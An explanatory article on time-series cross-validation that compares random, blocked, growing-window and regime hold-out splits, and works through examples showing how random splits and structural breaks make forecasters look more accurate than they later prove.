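# Blocked time-series splits for testing forecasters across structural breaks, and why random cross-validation overstates their performance

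## What does held-out error measure, and what is a structural break?

Time-series cross-validation is a family of methods for estimating how well a forecasting model will predict. A time series is a sequence of observations of one quantity in date order, such as monthly unemployment or daily electricity demand. A forecaster is any rule or fitted model that uses the observations up to one date to predict the value at a later date. Analysts can't measure a forecast's error until that later date arrives, so they fit the model to part of the historical record and measure its error on the part they held out.

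In much of statistics and machine learning, analysts choose the held-out data at random. This calls for caution with time series because neighbouring observations resemble one another and the process that generates a series can change, as economists suspect it did for many series around the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. Random selection usually makes a forecaster look better than it later proves, so some analysts test on contiguous blocks of dates instead.

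### Forecasts and their errors

The horizon of a forecast is the distance from the last observation available to the forecaster to the date it predicts. A prediction of June's unemployment from data up to March has a horizon of three months. Many models use lagged values, meaning earlier values of the series itself, as inputs. Lecture notes from the University of Houston give as an example the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value depends on the one before:

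yₜ = μ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is an intercept, ρ measures how much of the last value carries over, and εₜ is a shock with mean zero that past values do not help to predict. If μ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the latest value is 6, the forecast one step ahead is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. The forecast two steps ahead uses that 4 as its input, giving 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* defines the forecast error as the observation minus the forecast, y − ŷ. A loss function turns an error into a penalty. Squared-error loss squares the error. The average over many forecasts is the mean squared error (MSE), and its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the series. Squaring gives large errors great weight. For example, ninety-nine errors of size 1 and a single error of size 20 have a mean absolute error of 1.19 but an RMSE of 2.23.

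R² sets the squared errors against the spread of the data:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the values in the test. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a forecaster that always predicts ȳ scores 0, so a negative score means that the mean would have done better. A linear regression with an intercept cannot fall below 0 on its own training data, because least squares could always have settled on the mean. On other data it has no such protection. Suppose that the training values averaged 2, that the model always predicts 2, and that the test values turn out to be 5, 6 and 7. The squared errors sum to 50, the squared deviations from the test mean of 6 sum to 2, and R² is 1 − 50/2 = −24. The comparison is a little harsh, since no forecaster could have known ȳ in advance. Some analysts put the training mean in its place, which would lift the score in this example to 0.

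### Cross-validation for independent data

Held-out error is a fitted model's average loss on observations not used to fit it. Training error is a poor guide to future error because fitting adapts a model to chance patterns in the training data as well as to patterns that will recur. Held-out error avoids this problem, but a single test set gives a noisy measure. In one of Hyndman's examples, the RMSE is 52.56 on the training data and only 35.10 on the test data, most likely because the test period happened to be easy to forecast.

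K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst randomly assigns the observations to K groups of equal size, called folds, fits the model to all but one of them, and records the loss on each observation in the remaining fold. This is repeated until each fold has been held out once. The average of these losses is the estimate of held-out error. When the observations are dated and the assignment ignores the dates, the procedure is called random cross-validation.

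Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, analyse the method on the assumption that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every observation comes from the same probability distribution, and none carries information about any other. The order of the data then doesn't matter, and a held-out observation is related to the training data in the same way as an observation that will arrive next year. The model's expected loss is therefore the same on both, a conclusion that relies on both independence and identical distribution.

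Even then, cross-validation slightly overstates the model's error, because each fit uses fewer observations than the final one will. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports a simulation in which each split trained on 80 of 90 observations. The expected absolute error was 0.861 for models trained on 80 observations and 0.851 for models trained on all 90. That difference is negligible compared with how much the cross-validation estimate varies.

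The scatter is easy to underestimate. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, Bates and colleagues found that standard confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. Each observation is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the usual formula ignores this. Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical data sets from the same source. It is a weaker guide to the error of the particular model being tested.

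### Two ways a time series differs

Dependence between neighbouring values violates the independence part of the i.i.d. assumption. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own lagged values. In an AR(1) with ρ between −1 and 1, the correlation between values k steps apart is ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and still 0.35 between values ten steps apart. If an analyst picks one month at random for testing, the months on either side will usually be in the training data, whereas a real forecast can use only past data.

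The second half fails when the distribution changes over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties, such as its mean, variance and autocorrelation, do not change. TU Delft's *Time Series Stationarity* similarly describes an underlying random process whose properties do not depend on the time of observation.

A series can be strongly autocorrelated and still be stationary. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives the mean of an AR(1) as μ/(1 − ρ) and its variance as σ²/(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks. Neither formula depends on the date, so with fixed parameters the series is stationary even at ρ = 0.9. A series can also be non-stationary without containing a break. At ρ = 1 and μ = 0, the AR(1) becomes a random walk, whose variance grows with every step even though the rule for generating each step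 stays the same.

### Breaks in level, coefficients and variance

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the process that generates a series. The stretch between two breaks is a regime, within which the process is roughly constant. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write this as a linear regression with m breaks and therefore m + 1 regimes:

yₜ = xₜ′β + zₜ′δⱼ + uₜ

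The coefficients β on the inputs xₜ are the same in every regime, while the coefficients δⱼ on the inputs zₜ can differ in each regime j. The model is one of pure structural change if every coefficient can change, and of partial structural change if some stay fixed. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding such breaks, applies both versions to a three-equation model that includes output and house prices. The first analysis let all 12 coefficients change, and the second let only the coefficient on the previous quarter's house-price growth change in each equation, holding the other nine constant. Both analyses selected one break.

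An AR(1) process with μ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 3 shows how different kinds of break affect a forecaster. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 4. The table compares the one-step-ahead error of a model that keeps these parameters after the process changes with that of a model that has the new ones.

| Process | Mean | Standard deviation | MSE, old parameters | MSE, new parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
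| Before any break | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Level break: μ rises to 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Coefficient break: ρ rises to 0.8, μ falls to 0.4 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Variance break: σ² rises to 12 | 2 | 4.0 | 12 | 12 |

After the level break, the old model's forecasts are too low by 1 on average, and by 2 at long horizons. Errors keep the same sign for long stretches. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) shows a similar pattern in US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades.

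A coefficient break can be harder to notice. When the series stands at its mean of 2, the old and new parameters give the same forecast. When it stands at 6, the old model predicts 4 although the next value now averages 5.2. The extra error therefore comes when the series is far from normal. (The fall in μ keeps the mean in place for the sake of the example. Had μ stayed at 1, the mean would have risen to 5, so a change in a coefficient often brings a change in level with it.)

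The variance break doubles the RMSE but doesn't change the best forecast. Refitting therefore doesn't reduce the error, though the forecast intervals should be wider. Hansen gives a real example in which the variance fell, from a regression forecasting US GDP growth on quarterly data for 1960 to 2011. The error variance was 14.8 before 1983 and 4.9 afterwards, and a test strongly rejected constant variance. The evidence for a change in the regression's coefficients was much weaker. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.008, but a simulation method better suited to small samples gave 0.106.

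A change in a model's accuracy is therefore different from a break in its coefficients. Rossi argues that breaks in the parameters of interest are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change over time, and recommends evaluating the forecasts directly. They are not necessary because the variance break in the table changes the model's accuracy while its coefficients stay the same. They are not sufficient because if σ² fell to 2.4 at the same date as the coefficient break, the old model's MSE would still be 3, and the break would not be visible in its error record.

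### Lasting changes and short episodes

Three periods of recent economic history recur in work on this subject. The Great Moderation was a period of unusually steady growth and inflation, which Hakkio dates from the mid-1980s to 2007 in *The Great Moderation*. Stock and Watson, in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, put the standard deviation of annual US GDP growth at 2.7% for 1960–1983 and 1.6% for 1984–2001. The Great Recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009. Real GDP fell 4.3% from peak to trough and unemployment rose from 5% to a peak of 10%, according to Rich in *The Great Recession*. The COVID-19 recession lasted from February to April 2020, making it the shortest US recession on record, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021).

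The Great Moderation also shows why R² must be compared carefully across regimes. A forecaster of annual growth with an RMSE of 2 percentage points in both of Stock and Watson's periods would have an R² of about 0.45 in the first and −0.56 in the second. R² would fall even though the RMSE stayed the same, because growth varied less in the second period and predicting the mean was therefore more accurate.

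The Great Recession could be a structural break or a bad episode within a continuing regime. Hakkio, writing in 2013, leans towards the second interpretation for volatility. The economist Todd Clark had found that volatility rose after 2007 and then fell back to roughly its Great Moderation level. Rossi describes relationships between variables as changing abruptly during the recession. Both accounts can be true, because variances can return to their old values while coefficients do not, or coefficients can shift only for as long as a crisis lasts.

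The pandemic is even harder to classify. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, considers a statistical summary of US real activity that fell four standard deviations below its mean in the 2008 crisis. Without adjustment, the same measure would have been 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020. Ng notes that one could treat such values as outliers, as a shift in the distribution of ordinary economic shocks, or as the effect of a new kind of shock, and chooses the last. On this view, COVID-19 was a large and persistent health event, which fits poorly with treating it as a few unusual months. Ng estimates that economic uncertainty was still high at the end of 2020, after real activity had recovered.

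Models need different components to handle structural breaks and outliers. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) uses parameters that drift over time to capture structural breaks, but notes that these may not handle the pandemic's outliers, and so adds an error term that allows for extreme values. Ignoring the problem can distort a model's estimates. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) reports that adding ten months of pandemic data to a model of employment and spending on durable goods completely changed their estimated responses to shocks.

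How long a change must persist to count as lasting is partly a matter of convention. Hansen recommends searching for breaks only in the middle 70% of a sample, which in the GDP data leaves at least seven years on either side. The house-price analysis in *sysbreak* required every regime to last at least 40 quarters when all coefficients could change. Under such rules, the two-month recession of 2020 cannot be a separate regime, but it is unclear whether the years after it form one. Ng, with data to December 2020, judged that there were "not enough post-COVID data to model the instabilities adequately". In late 2026, a quarterly series has about 25 observations since the trough, well below the 40 required in the house-price analysis.

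## How do random, blocked and rolling splits divide a series?

A splitting scheme is a list of pairs of sets of observations. For each pair, the analyst fits the model to the training set and measures its loss on the test set. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, writes the resulting estimate of held-out error as

L̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓ(yₜ, ŷₜ)

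Here k is the number of pairs, nᵢ is the size of the i-th test set, the inner sum runs over the dates in that test set, ℓ is the loss function, and ŷₜ is the forecast from the model fitted to the matching training set. Random, blocked and rolling schemes all use this formula and differ only in how they choose the training and test sets.

An observation in this setting is usually a row containing a target and its inputs. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019), row t has yₜ as its target and the previous p values of the series as its inputs, so the same value occurs in several rows. If row 12 is in the test set and row 13 is in the training set, y₁₂ is both a test target and a training input.

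### Twenty observations in five folds

The example series has 20 observations in five consecutive blocks, from B₁ (observations 1–4) to B₅ (observations 17–20). The table gives each scheme's rule and an example train-test pair.

| Scheme | Rule | Train | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | Test on one randomly drawn fold, train on all other observations | the other 16 | 3, 8, 13, 18 |
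| Blocked cross-validation | Test on Bⱼ, train on all other blocks | 1–8 and 13–20 | 9–12 |
| Blocked cross-validation with a gap of h = 1 | The same, but drop training observations within h of Bⱼ | 1–7 and 14–20 | 9–12 |
| Growing window | Test on Bⱼ, train on every earlier block | 1–8 | 9–12 |
| Sliding window | Test on Bⱼ, train on the w blocks just before it (here w = 2) | 5–12 | 13–16 |
| Repeated holdout | Draw a date at random, train on a window ending there, test on the window after it (here the date is 11) | 4–11 | 12–15 |
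| Within-block split | Train on the early part of Bⱼ, test on its late part | 9–11 | 12 |
| Regime hold-out, with a break after 12 | Test on one whole regime, train on the rest | 1–12 | 13–20 |

The table shows one possible random fold. Across all possible random folds, a test observation away from the ends of the series has a 0.70 probability of having both neighbours in training and a 0.98 probability of having at least one. In the blocked fold without a gap, observations 9 and 12 each have one neighbour in training, while 10 and 11 have none.

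The growing window yields four pairs from five blocks, because the first block has nothing before it to train on. *TimeSeriesSplit*, in the Python library scikit-learn, implements this scheme, and capping the training size makes the window slide instead. The number of splits is the number of pairs, not blocks, so this example needs 4. The default of 5 would give an opening training window of five observations followed by five test blocks of three.

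The training set in the example grows from 4 observations to 16 while the test set stays at 4, so the average combines models fitted to very different amounts of data. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, a study of fuel use on a Canadian icebreaker. They divided the record into ten parts, skipped the first five as too short a history, and split each growing window 80:20 by date. This keeps the ratio of training to test data fixed, but successive test sets overlap.

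A model built to predict the next value still forecasts one step ahead throughout a test block of four observations. In the growing-window pair, for example, row 12 has y₁₁ as an input, although the model's coefficients come from data up to observation 8. An analyst who wants the error at four steps ahead has to build the rows for that horizon.

With a single break, a regime hold-out is an ordinary split into an early and a late part, with the edge placed at the break. Blocked cross-validation also tests on 13–16, in the new regime, but its training set for that fold includes 17–20, so the model has already learned from that regime. An analyst can also reverse the hold-out, training on 13–20 and testing on 1–12.

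### What each scheme estimates

Random cross-validation estimates how well a model fills in isolated missing values when most of the surrounding values are available. Blocked cross-validation estimates how well the model fills in a missing stretch from data on both sides. An engineer might need to do this to reconstruct the readings from a week when a sensor failed. Forecasting is a different task because only data from before the stretch is available.

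The growing window, the sliding window and repeated holdout all estimate how well a model forecasts future values. The choice between the first two should match how the analyst will refit the model in use. A sliding window suits an analyst who plans to discard old data, and Schnaubelt cites Swanson and White's 1997 argument that this helps when older observations have become less relevant. Repeated holdout covers many possible starting dates, but its test windows overlap.

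Schnaubelt traces an early description of rolling evaluation to 1972 and cites a 2000 review by Tashman that compared several versions. In the basic form, called rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst moves one observation at a time from the test set to the training set, refits the model after each move, and tests it on all the remaining observations. This gives the latest observations the most weight, since they appear in every test set. However, models fitted only to very early data then predict some of these late observations. Testing each model only on a short block after its training window avoids this problem. Cerqueira and colleagues report that Tashman recommended using several test periods to make the estimate more robust.

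If each block lies within a single regime, the within-block split estimates performance inside that regime. Chittamuru and colleagues used three blocks, training on the first 90% of each, and suggest the scheme for records that span distinct voyages, missions or seasons. No data pass from one block to another, so the spread of the results indicates how consistently the model performs across blocks. However, the training sets are short. In the 20-observation example, each model is trained on three observations.

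A regime hold-out estimates how well a model transfers to an unseen regime. It is the only scheme in the table that guarantees the model has no training data from the regime it is tested on. A rolling test can include the same situation when a test block begins just after a break, but its average mixes that block with many others. The scheme whose estimate comes closest to a forecaster's later error depends on how much the series changes, and has to be found empirically.

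### Several schemes called "blocked"

Snijders proposed in 1988 that analysts use contiguous stretches of a series as validation sets. Schnaubelt calls the k-fold version "blocked cross-validation", as do Cerqueira and colleagues. In this version, the model trains on every block except the one held out for validation. Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez use the term in the same sense in *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, and say the method's advantage is that it makes full use of the data.

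Other writers use "blocked" differently. Chittamuru and colleagues call the scheme with contiguous folds "sequential k-fold" and reserve "blocked" for the within-block split. So does a tutorial from the programming-book publisher Packt, whose code trains on the first 80% of each block and tests on the last 20%. *Blocked Cross-Validation Splits*, a function in the statistical language R, uses a growing window, training on all indices before the test block. For the block 9–12, the contiguous-fold scheme trains on 1–8 and 13–20, the within-block split trains on 9–11 and tests on 12, and the growing window trains on 1–8.

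In the Packt tutorial, the two schemes known as "blocked cross-validation" give very different results. The tutorial fits a penalised linear regression to daily prices of the cryptocurrency ether and reports R² under several schemes. Ordinary k-fold without shuffling, which is blocked cross-validation in Schnaubelt's sense, gave an average of −103. The within-block split, which the tutorial calls blocked cross-validation, gave −15.5. The standard deviations across folds were 206 and 27, so these results do not show which scheme is better.

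The word "rolling" is also ambiguous. *Regression Model Selection Under General Conditions* (Lusompa, 2025) uses it for a window of fixed length and calls a growing window "recursive", but in rolling-origin evaluation the training set grows. Readers can be sure which scheme a study used only if it gives its training and test dates.

### Gaps, h-block and hv-block

Contiguous folds still leave training observations right beside the test set, which can be a problem. Suppose an analyst holds out only observation 10 of an autoregression. The shock at that date affects y₁₀ and, through the autoregression, also y₁₁ and y₁₂, which remain in the training set. The fitted coefficients therefore depend partly on the shock that the test should treat as unknown. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every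 fold is a single observation, is generally biased for this reason, even when past values do not help predict the shocks. The bias disappears as the series grows, and Lusompa suggests block methods as a possible remedy for short series.

Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests on one observation at a time and drops the h observations on each side from the training set. *Cross-Validatory Model Selection for Bayesian Autoregressions with Exogenous Regressors* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a series of 20 observations and h = 3. Testing on observation 10 then leaves observations 1–6 and 14–20 for training.

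In *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, Racine (2000) widened the test set to 2v + 1 consecutive observations and called the result hv-block cross-validation. With v = 2 and h = 3, a test set centred on observation 10 covers 8–12, and the model trains on 1–4 and 16–20. The test set moves forward one observation at a time, which gives 16 training and test pairs for a series of 20. Test sets near the ends have fewer neighbouring observations to drop, so testing on 1–5 removes only 6–8.

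Racine made the change because of how h-block chooses between models. Suppose the data follow an AR(1) and an analyst compares an AR(1) with an AR(2), which adds a second lag. Both models are correct, because the AR(2) includes the case where its second coefficient is zero, but the AR(1) is simpler. Cross-validation is consistent if the probability that it chooses the simplest correct model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Shao studied this property in 1993, and Racine found that h-block lacks it. According to Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, h-block tends to choose larger models.

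The cause is the tiny test set. *Consistency of Cross Validation (2008)* notes that in linear regression leave-one-out is equivalent, for large samples, to the Akaike information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each coefficient. By chance, a superfluous coefficient improves the fit by more than that penalty about 16% of the time, however long the series. Shao's result implies that cross-validation reliably separates two correct linear models only when the test set takes up nearly all the data. Racine therefore required the ratio of test to training observations to go to infinity. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation that ratio is 1 to 4. A model trained on a small fraction of the series would be of little use to an analyst who wants to know the error of one trained on all of it.

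The consistency of hv-block is less certain than its reputation suggests. Racine relied on Shao's proof, which requires every pair of observations to appear together in the same number of test sets, but Zheng pointed out that contiguous test sets can't meet this condition. In a series of ten with v = 2, observations 5 and 6 share four test sets, while 1 and 10 share none. Racine's simulations favoured hv-block in long series, but Zheng concluded that its theoretical consistency remained an open question. Zheng also checked 64 later papers that cited Racine and found that none had pointed out the mistake and ten had repeated it.

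The objection to h-block is also limited, because Lusompa proved that the method selects the best model in the limit if at most one candidate is correct and h becomes small relative to the length of the series. When several candidates are correct, it still selects one of them, though perhaps not the simplest. This matters little for forecasting, since an unnecessary coefficient does little harm in a long series.

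Moving the test set one observation at a time also requires many fits. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), considered a form that needs fewer fits, with k separate blocks and h observations removed on either side of the test block. The table lists this as the version with a gap. Schnaubelt's printed formula for it shortens the test block and returns the removed observations to the training set. Taken literally, the formula would test on 10–11 and train on 1–9 and 12–20, which leaves no gap.

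### Purging and embargo

In finance, the target often spans several days, such as the return over the next two days, so two rows with different dates can still overlap in time. Marcos López de Prado, a researcher in quantitative finance, developed purged cross-validation in 2017 to deal with this form of temporal leakage.

Suppose the target at each date depends on the next two observations, and the test block is again rows 9–12. The targets in rows 7 and 8 depend on observations in the test block, and the target in row 12 depends on observations 13 and 14. Purging therefore drops rows 7, 8, 13 and 14 from training. An embargo then removes a further share of the rows after the test block, in case events in the block affect later data with a delay. An embargo of 5% of the series would remove one row here, row 15. The embargo applies only after the test block because a forecaster would legitimately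 have the earlier data.

López de Prado also proposed a combinatorial version, which tests on every combination of a fixed number of blocks. With five blocks and two in each test set, it gives ten train-test pairs instead of five, and each block is tested four times.

### Choosing a gap and paying for it

The size of the gap depends partly on how the analyst builds the rows. With p lags as inputs, two rows share at least one value if they are p or fewer steps apart, so a gap of p observations removes all shared values. In a rolling evaluation, the gap also depends on the forecast horizon. A three-step-ahead forecast of observation 9 uses data up to observation 6. Rows with targets 7 and 8 are not yet complete at that point, so the analyst should drop them from training. In general, a horizon of H steps requires a gap of at least H − 1 observations.

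These rules remove shared or unavailable values but not all dependence. Schnaubelt recommends choosing h so that observations at least h apart are independent. In an AR(1) process, the correlation never reaches zero, so the analyst has to pick a threshold. Keeping the correlation between the test observation and the nearest training observation below 0.05 requires a gap of 4 observations if ρ = 0.5 and 28 if ρ = 0.9. If the test observation is in the middle of a series of 100, a gap of 28 on each side removes more than half of the available training data.

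The interval between observations also matters. The icebreaker data has one observation per second, so a gap of one observation lasts one second, and almost nothing about the ship changes in that time.

Burman and colleagues preferred to make the gap h a fixed proportion of the series. Cooper and colleagues report that they considered this conservative but appropriate, because analysts seldom know the dependence structure. Earlier work had allowed h to shrink toward zero as a share of the series as the series grows, and Lusompa's proof also allows this. The difference is considerable in practice, since a gap of 10% would remove 24 months on each side of the test set in 20 years of monthly data.

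With blocks, a gap of h removes at most 2h training observations per fold. With random folds, it removes far more, because every isolated test observation needs its own gap. Cerqueira and colleagues call random folds with gaps "modified cross-validation" and warn that the method can leave too little data to fit the model properly. In the table's random fold, a gap of 1 around test observations 3, 8, 13 and 18 removes 8 of the 16 training observations, and a gap of 2 removes all of them.

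Too wide a gap also makes model selection less reliable. In simulations of autoregressions with outside inputs, Cooper and colleagues found that cross-validation chose the worse model more often when the gap or the test block was very small or very large than when it was of intermediate size. Discarding all data after the test block, as rolling evaluation does, is an extreme case of a wide gap, and it led to substantially more wrong choices than schemes that kept the later data. However, Cooper and colleagues were comparing models of stationary series, and they do not claim that training on later data gives an accurate estimate of a model's error.

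A gap reduces dependence because the correlation between two values in an AR(1) series fades with distance, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the regimes on either side of a structural break. In the earlier example of a level break, the old model's MSE is 4 whether the training data end one month or five years before the test. A fold with a gap can also train on both regimes. With a break after observation 12 and a gap of 1, the blocked fold that tests on 13–16 still trains on 1–11 from the old regime and 18–20 from the new one.

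## Why does random cross-validation make forecasters look better than they are?

A random split gives a model information about its test points that a real forecaster would not have had. This information comes from training observations that nearly duplicate a test observation, from input windows that share values across the split, and from data recorded after a structural break. Models differ in how much of this information they can use, so the same split can badly understate one model's error but give a roughly correct estimate of another's.

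### Near-duplicates beside the test points

Suppose a crude model forecasts an AR(1) series with ρ = 0.9 and variance 1 by copying the training value nearest in date. In random five-fold cross-validation of a long series, a test point has at least one adjacent point in the training set about 96% of the time, so the model nearly always copies a value one step away. The expected squared difference between two values with correlation r is 2(1 − r), so the estimated MSE is about 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. To forecast ten steps ahead, the model has to copy a value from ten steps back. The correlation at that distance is 0.35, and the MSE is 2(1 − 0.35) = 1.3.

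*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) gives a general formula for this bias under squared-error loss. In simplified notation it is

optimistic bias = 2(C_cv − C_use)

where C_cv is the average covariance between a held-out value and the model's prediction of it during cross-validation, and C_use is the same covariance for a value that the model will predict in use. In the example, the bias is 2(0.90 − 0.35) = 1.1. If the two covariances are equal, this bias is zero, however strongly the training observations correlate with one another.

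The distance between training and test points matters more than the amount of later data in training. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that, for losses no larger than M, dependence on later training data changes the expected loss at a test point by at most 2Mβ(d). Here d is the distance to the nearest later training point, and β(d) measures how strongly parts of the series d steps apart depend on each other. Random and blocked five-fold cross-validation use the same amount of later data, but the random version puts some of it right beside almost every test point, while the blocked version does so only at the edges of blocks. The formula gives an upper limit, so a model that cannot exploit nearby points may show hardly any bias.

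A model can exploit training observations close in time to the test observations if its inputs, such as the date or a combination of slow-moving variables, identify when an observation was made. The model also has to be flexible enough to memorise individual cases. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested this by copying test rows into the training data of up to 2,047 classification data sets. The copies raised the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, for all six types of model. Relative to the variation between data sets, unconstrained decision trees and nearest-neighbour models gained most, and simple probabilistic models and logistic regression gained least. AUC rose by 0.011 more for decision trees than for logistic regression when the copies amounted to 5%, and by 0.064 more when they amounted to 30%.

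Observations can be near-duplicates without being neighbours in a single series. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) examines models that predict which lines of code developers will delete. Developers often delete many lines together. The 100 largest deletions accounted for 44% of the lines that were added in one half-year and deleted within a year. Splitting the data by file still leaves lines from the same deletion in both the training and test sets. With this split, the models put 83% of pairs of lines in the right order. The figure fell to about 75% when lines added in the same batch of changes were kept in the same set, and to 72% when the models predicted forward in time.

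### Windows that share values

When a model's inputs are windows of L consecutive values, each starting s steps after the previous one, neighbouring windows share a fraction (L − s)/L of their values. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives an example in which windows of 700 sensor readings start one reading apart and so overlap by 99.86%. If an analyst splits these windows at random into training and test sets, most test windows have an almost exact copy in the training set.

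The same work compared runs that differed only in the step between windows, scoring them by precision averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Increasing the step from 2 to 20 lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.042, and increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Part of the fall occurs because a longer step also produces fewer training windows.

Targets can overlap as well, and this alone can make a model look skilled when its targets are unpredictable. Li simulated series of 3,000 independent random returns. The target on each date was the sum of the next 20 returns, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. Past returns can't predict these targets, so the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes is zero. For each forecast, the model copied the target of the training row with the most similar inputs. The measured correlation was 0.32 under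 random five-fold cross-validation and 0.004 under blocked five-fold cross-validation.

The spurious skill arises because moving averages change slowly, so the most similar training row is often adjacent to the test row. Their targets then share 19 of 20 returns, an overlap that purging removes. Li then removed all training rows within a given distance of each test row. The correlation was 0.34 with no gap, 0.13 with a gap of 2, 0.04 with a gap of 6, and indistinguishable from zero with a gap of 16 or more.

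Another remedy is to split the raw series before cutting it into windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this with sensor records from machines that run until they fail. It divides each record into contiguous chunks, randomly assigns whole chunks to training, validation or test, and then cuts windows within each chunk, so the sets share no readings. However, some training chunks are still later than the test chunks, so the model may learn about conditions that a forecaster could not yet have observed.

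### Data from after a break

Suppose a series changes level and the analyst holds out only some of the observations from after the break. The model can learn the new level from the ones left in training, but a forecaster working just before the break would have had none of them.

This advantage doesn't depend on autocorrelation. Even if the observations are independent, later training data reveal the distribution that the test data come from. For this reason, as Li also argues, a gap doesn't remove the advantage.

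Later data improve the point forecasts after a change in level or in coefficients, but not after a change in variance alone.

### A worked example with 200 observations

An example with independent noise isolates the effect of a break, because no observation carries information about the noise in its neighbours. The example series has 200 observations: the first 100 have a mean of 0, the last 100 have a mean of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1 throughout.

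Model A is a regression tree whose only input is the date. It divides the dates into segments and predicts the training mean within each one. We assume that it finds the break exactly whenever its training data contain both levels, and makes no other division. If the training data include m observations from the test point's regime, the prediction is their mean, which has a variance of 1/m, so the expected MSE is 1 + 1/m. If all n training observations come from the other regime, the prediction is also wrong by 4 on average, and the expected MSE is 1 + 1/n + 16.

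Model B repeats the last observed value. It has nothing to fit, so the training set doesn't affect it. Within a regime, its error is the difference between two independent noise terms, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. At observation 101, the jump in level adds 16 to the expected squared error, bringing it to 18.

| Scheme | Expected MSE of A | Expected MSE of B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5-fold | 1 + 1/80 = 1.01 | 2 + 16/199 = 2.08 |
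| Blocked 5-fold | [4(1 + 1/60) + (1 + 1/80)]/5 = 1.02 | (4 × 2 + 2.4)/5 = 2.08 |
| Growing window, four test blocks | (1.025 + 9.0125 + 1.05 + 1.017)/4 = 3.03 | (3 × 2 + 2.4)/4 = 2.10 |
| Within-block split, 80 train and 20 test per regime | 1 + 1/80 = 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Regime hold-out, train 1–100 and test 101–200 | 1 + 1/100 + 16 = 17.01 | (99 × 2 + 18)/100 = 2.16 |

Under random five-fold cross-validation, model A trains on about 80 observations from each regime. (The 199 in the calculation for model B is the number of observations that have a predecessor to copy.)

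In blocked five-fold cross-validation, each block has 40 observations. Four blocks each lie within a single regime, and holding one out leaves 60 observations from that regime in training. The middle block, 81–120, contains 20 observations from each regime, leaving 80 from each in training. The jump affects Model B's average only in this block, raising it to 2 + 16/40 = 2.4.

The growing window uses the same blocks but trains only on earlier ones:

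- Training on 1–40 and testing on 41–80 gives 1 + 1/40 = 1.025.
- Training on 1–80 and testing on 81–120 gives 1 + 1/80 for the 20 observations before the break and 1 + 1/80 + 16 for the 20 after it, an average of 9.0125.
- Training on 1–120 and testing on 121–160 gives 1 + 1/20 = 1.05, because 20 observations from the new regime are now available.
- Training on 1–160 and testing on 161–200 gives 1 + 1/60 = 1.017.

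The ranking of the two models depends on the scheme. Model A's MSE is about half of model B's under random five-fold cross-validation, but nearly eight times model B's in the regime hold-out. The growing window also favours model B, although averaging over four blocks hides most of model A's poor performance, which is confined to 20 of the 160 test observations.

Blocked cross-validation gives almost the same result as random cross-validation. Its test blocks are contiguous, but every training set still contains at least 60 observations from the new regime, and even ten would bring model A's MSE in that regime down to 1.1. To measure how much a break worsens forecasts, the analyst has to keep the whole new regime out of training, not just the test block.

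The results depend slightly on the assumption that model A finds the break exactly. A real tree usually splits halfway between the training dates nearest the break. With block 81–120 held out, that point is 100.5, which is correct only because the break is in the middle of the block. If the break came after observation 90, the tree would assign ten test observations to the wrong regime, and the blocked estimate would rise from 1.02 to about 1.8, still far below 17.

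If the level stays at 4 after observation 200, model A trained on the full series will have an expected MSE of 1 + 1/100 = 1.01, in line with the random cross-validation estimate. That estimate is much too low only for a period that follows another break.

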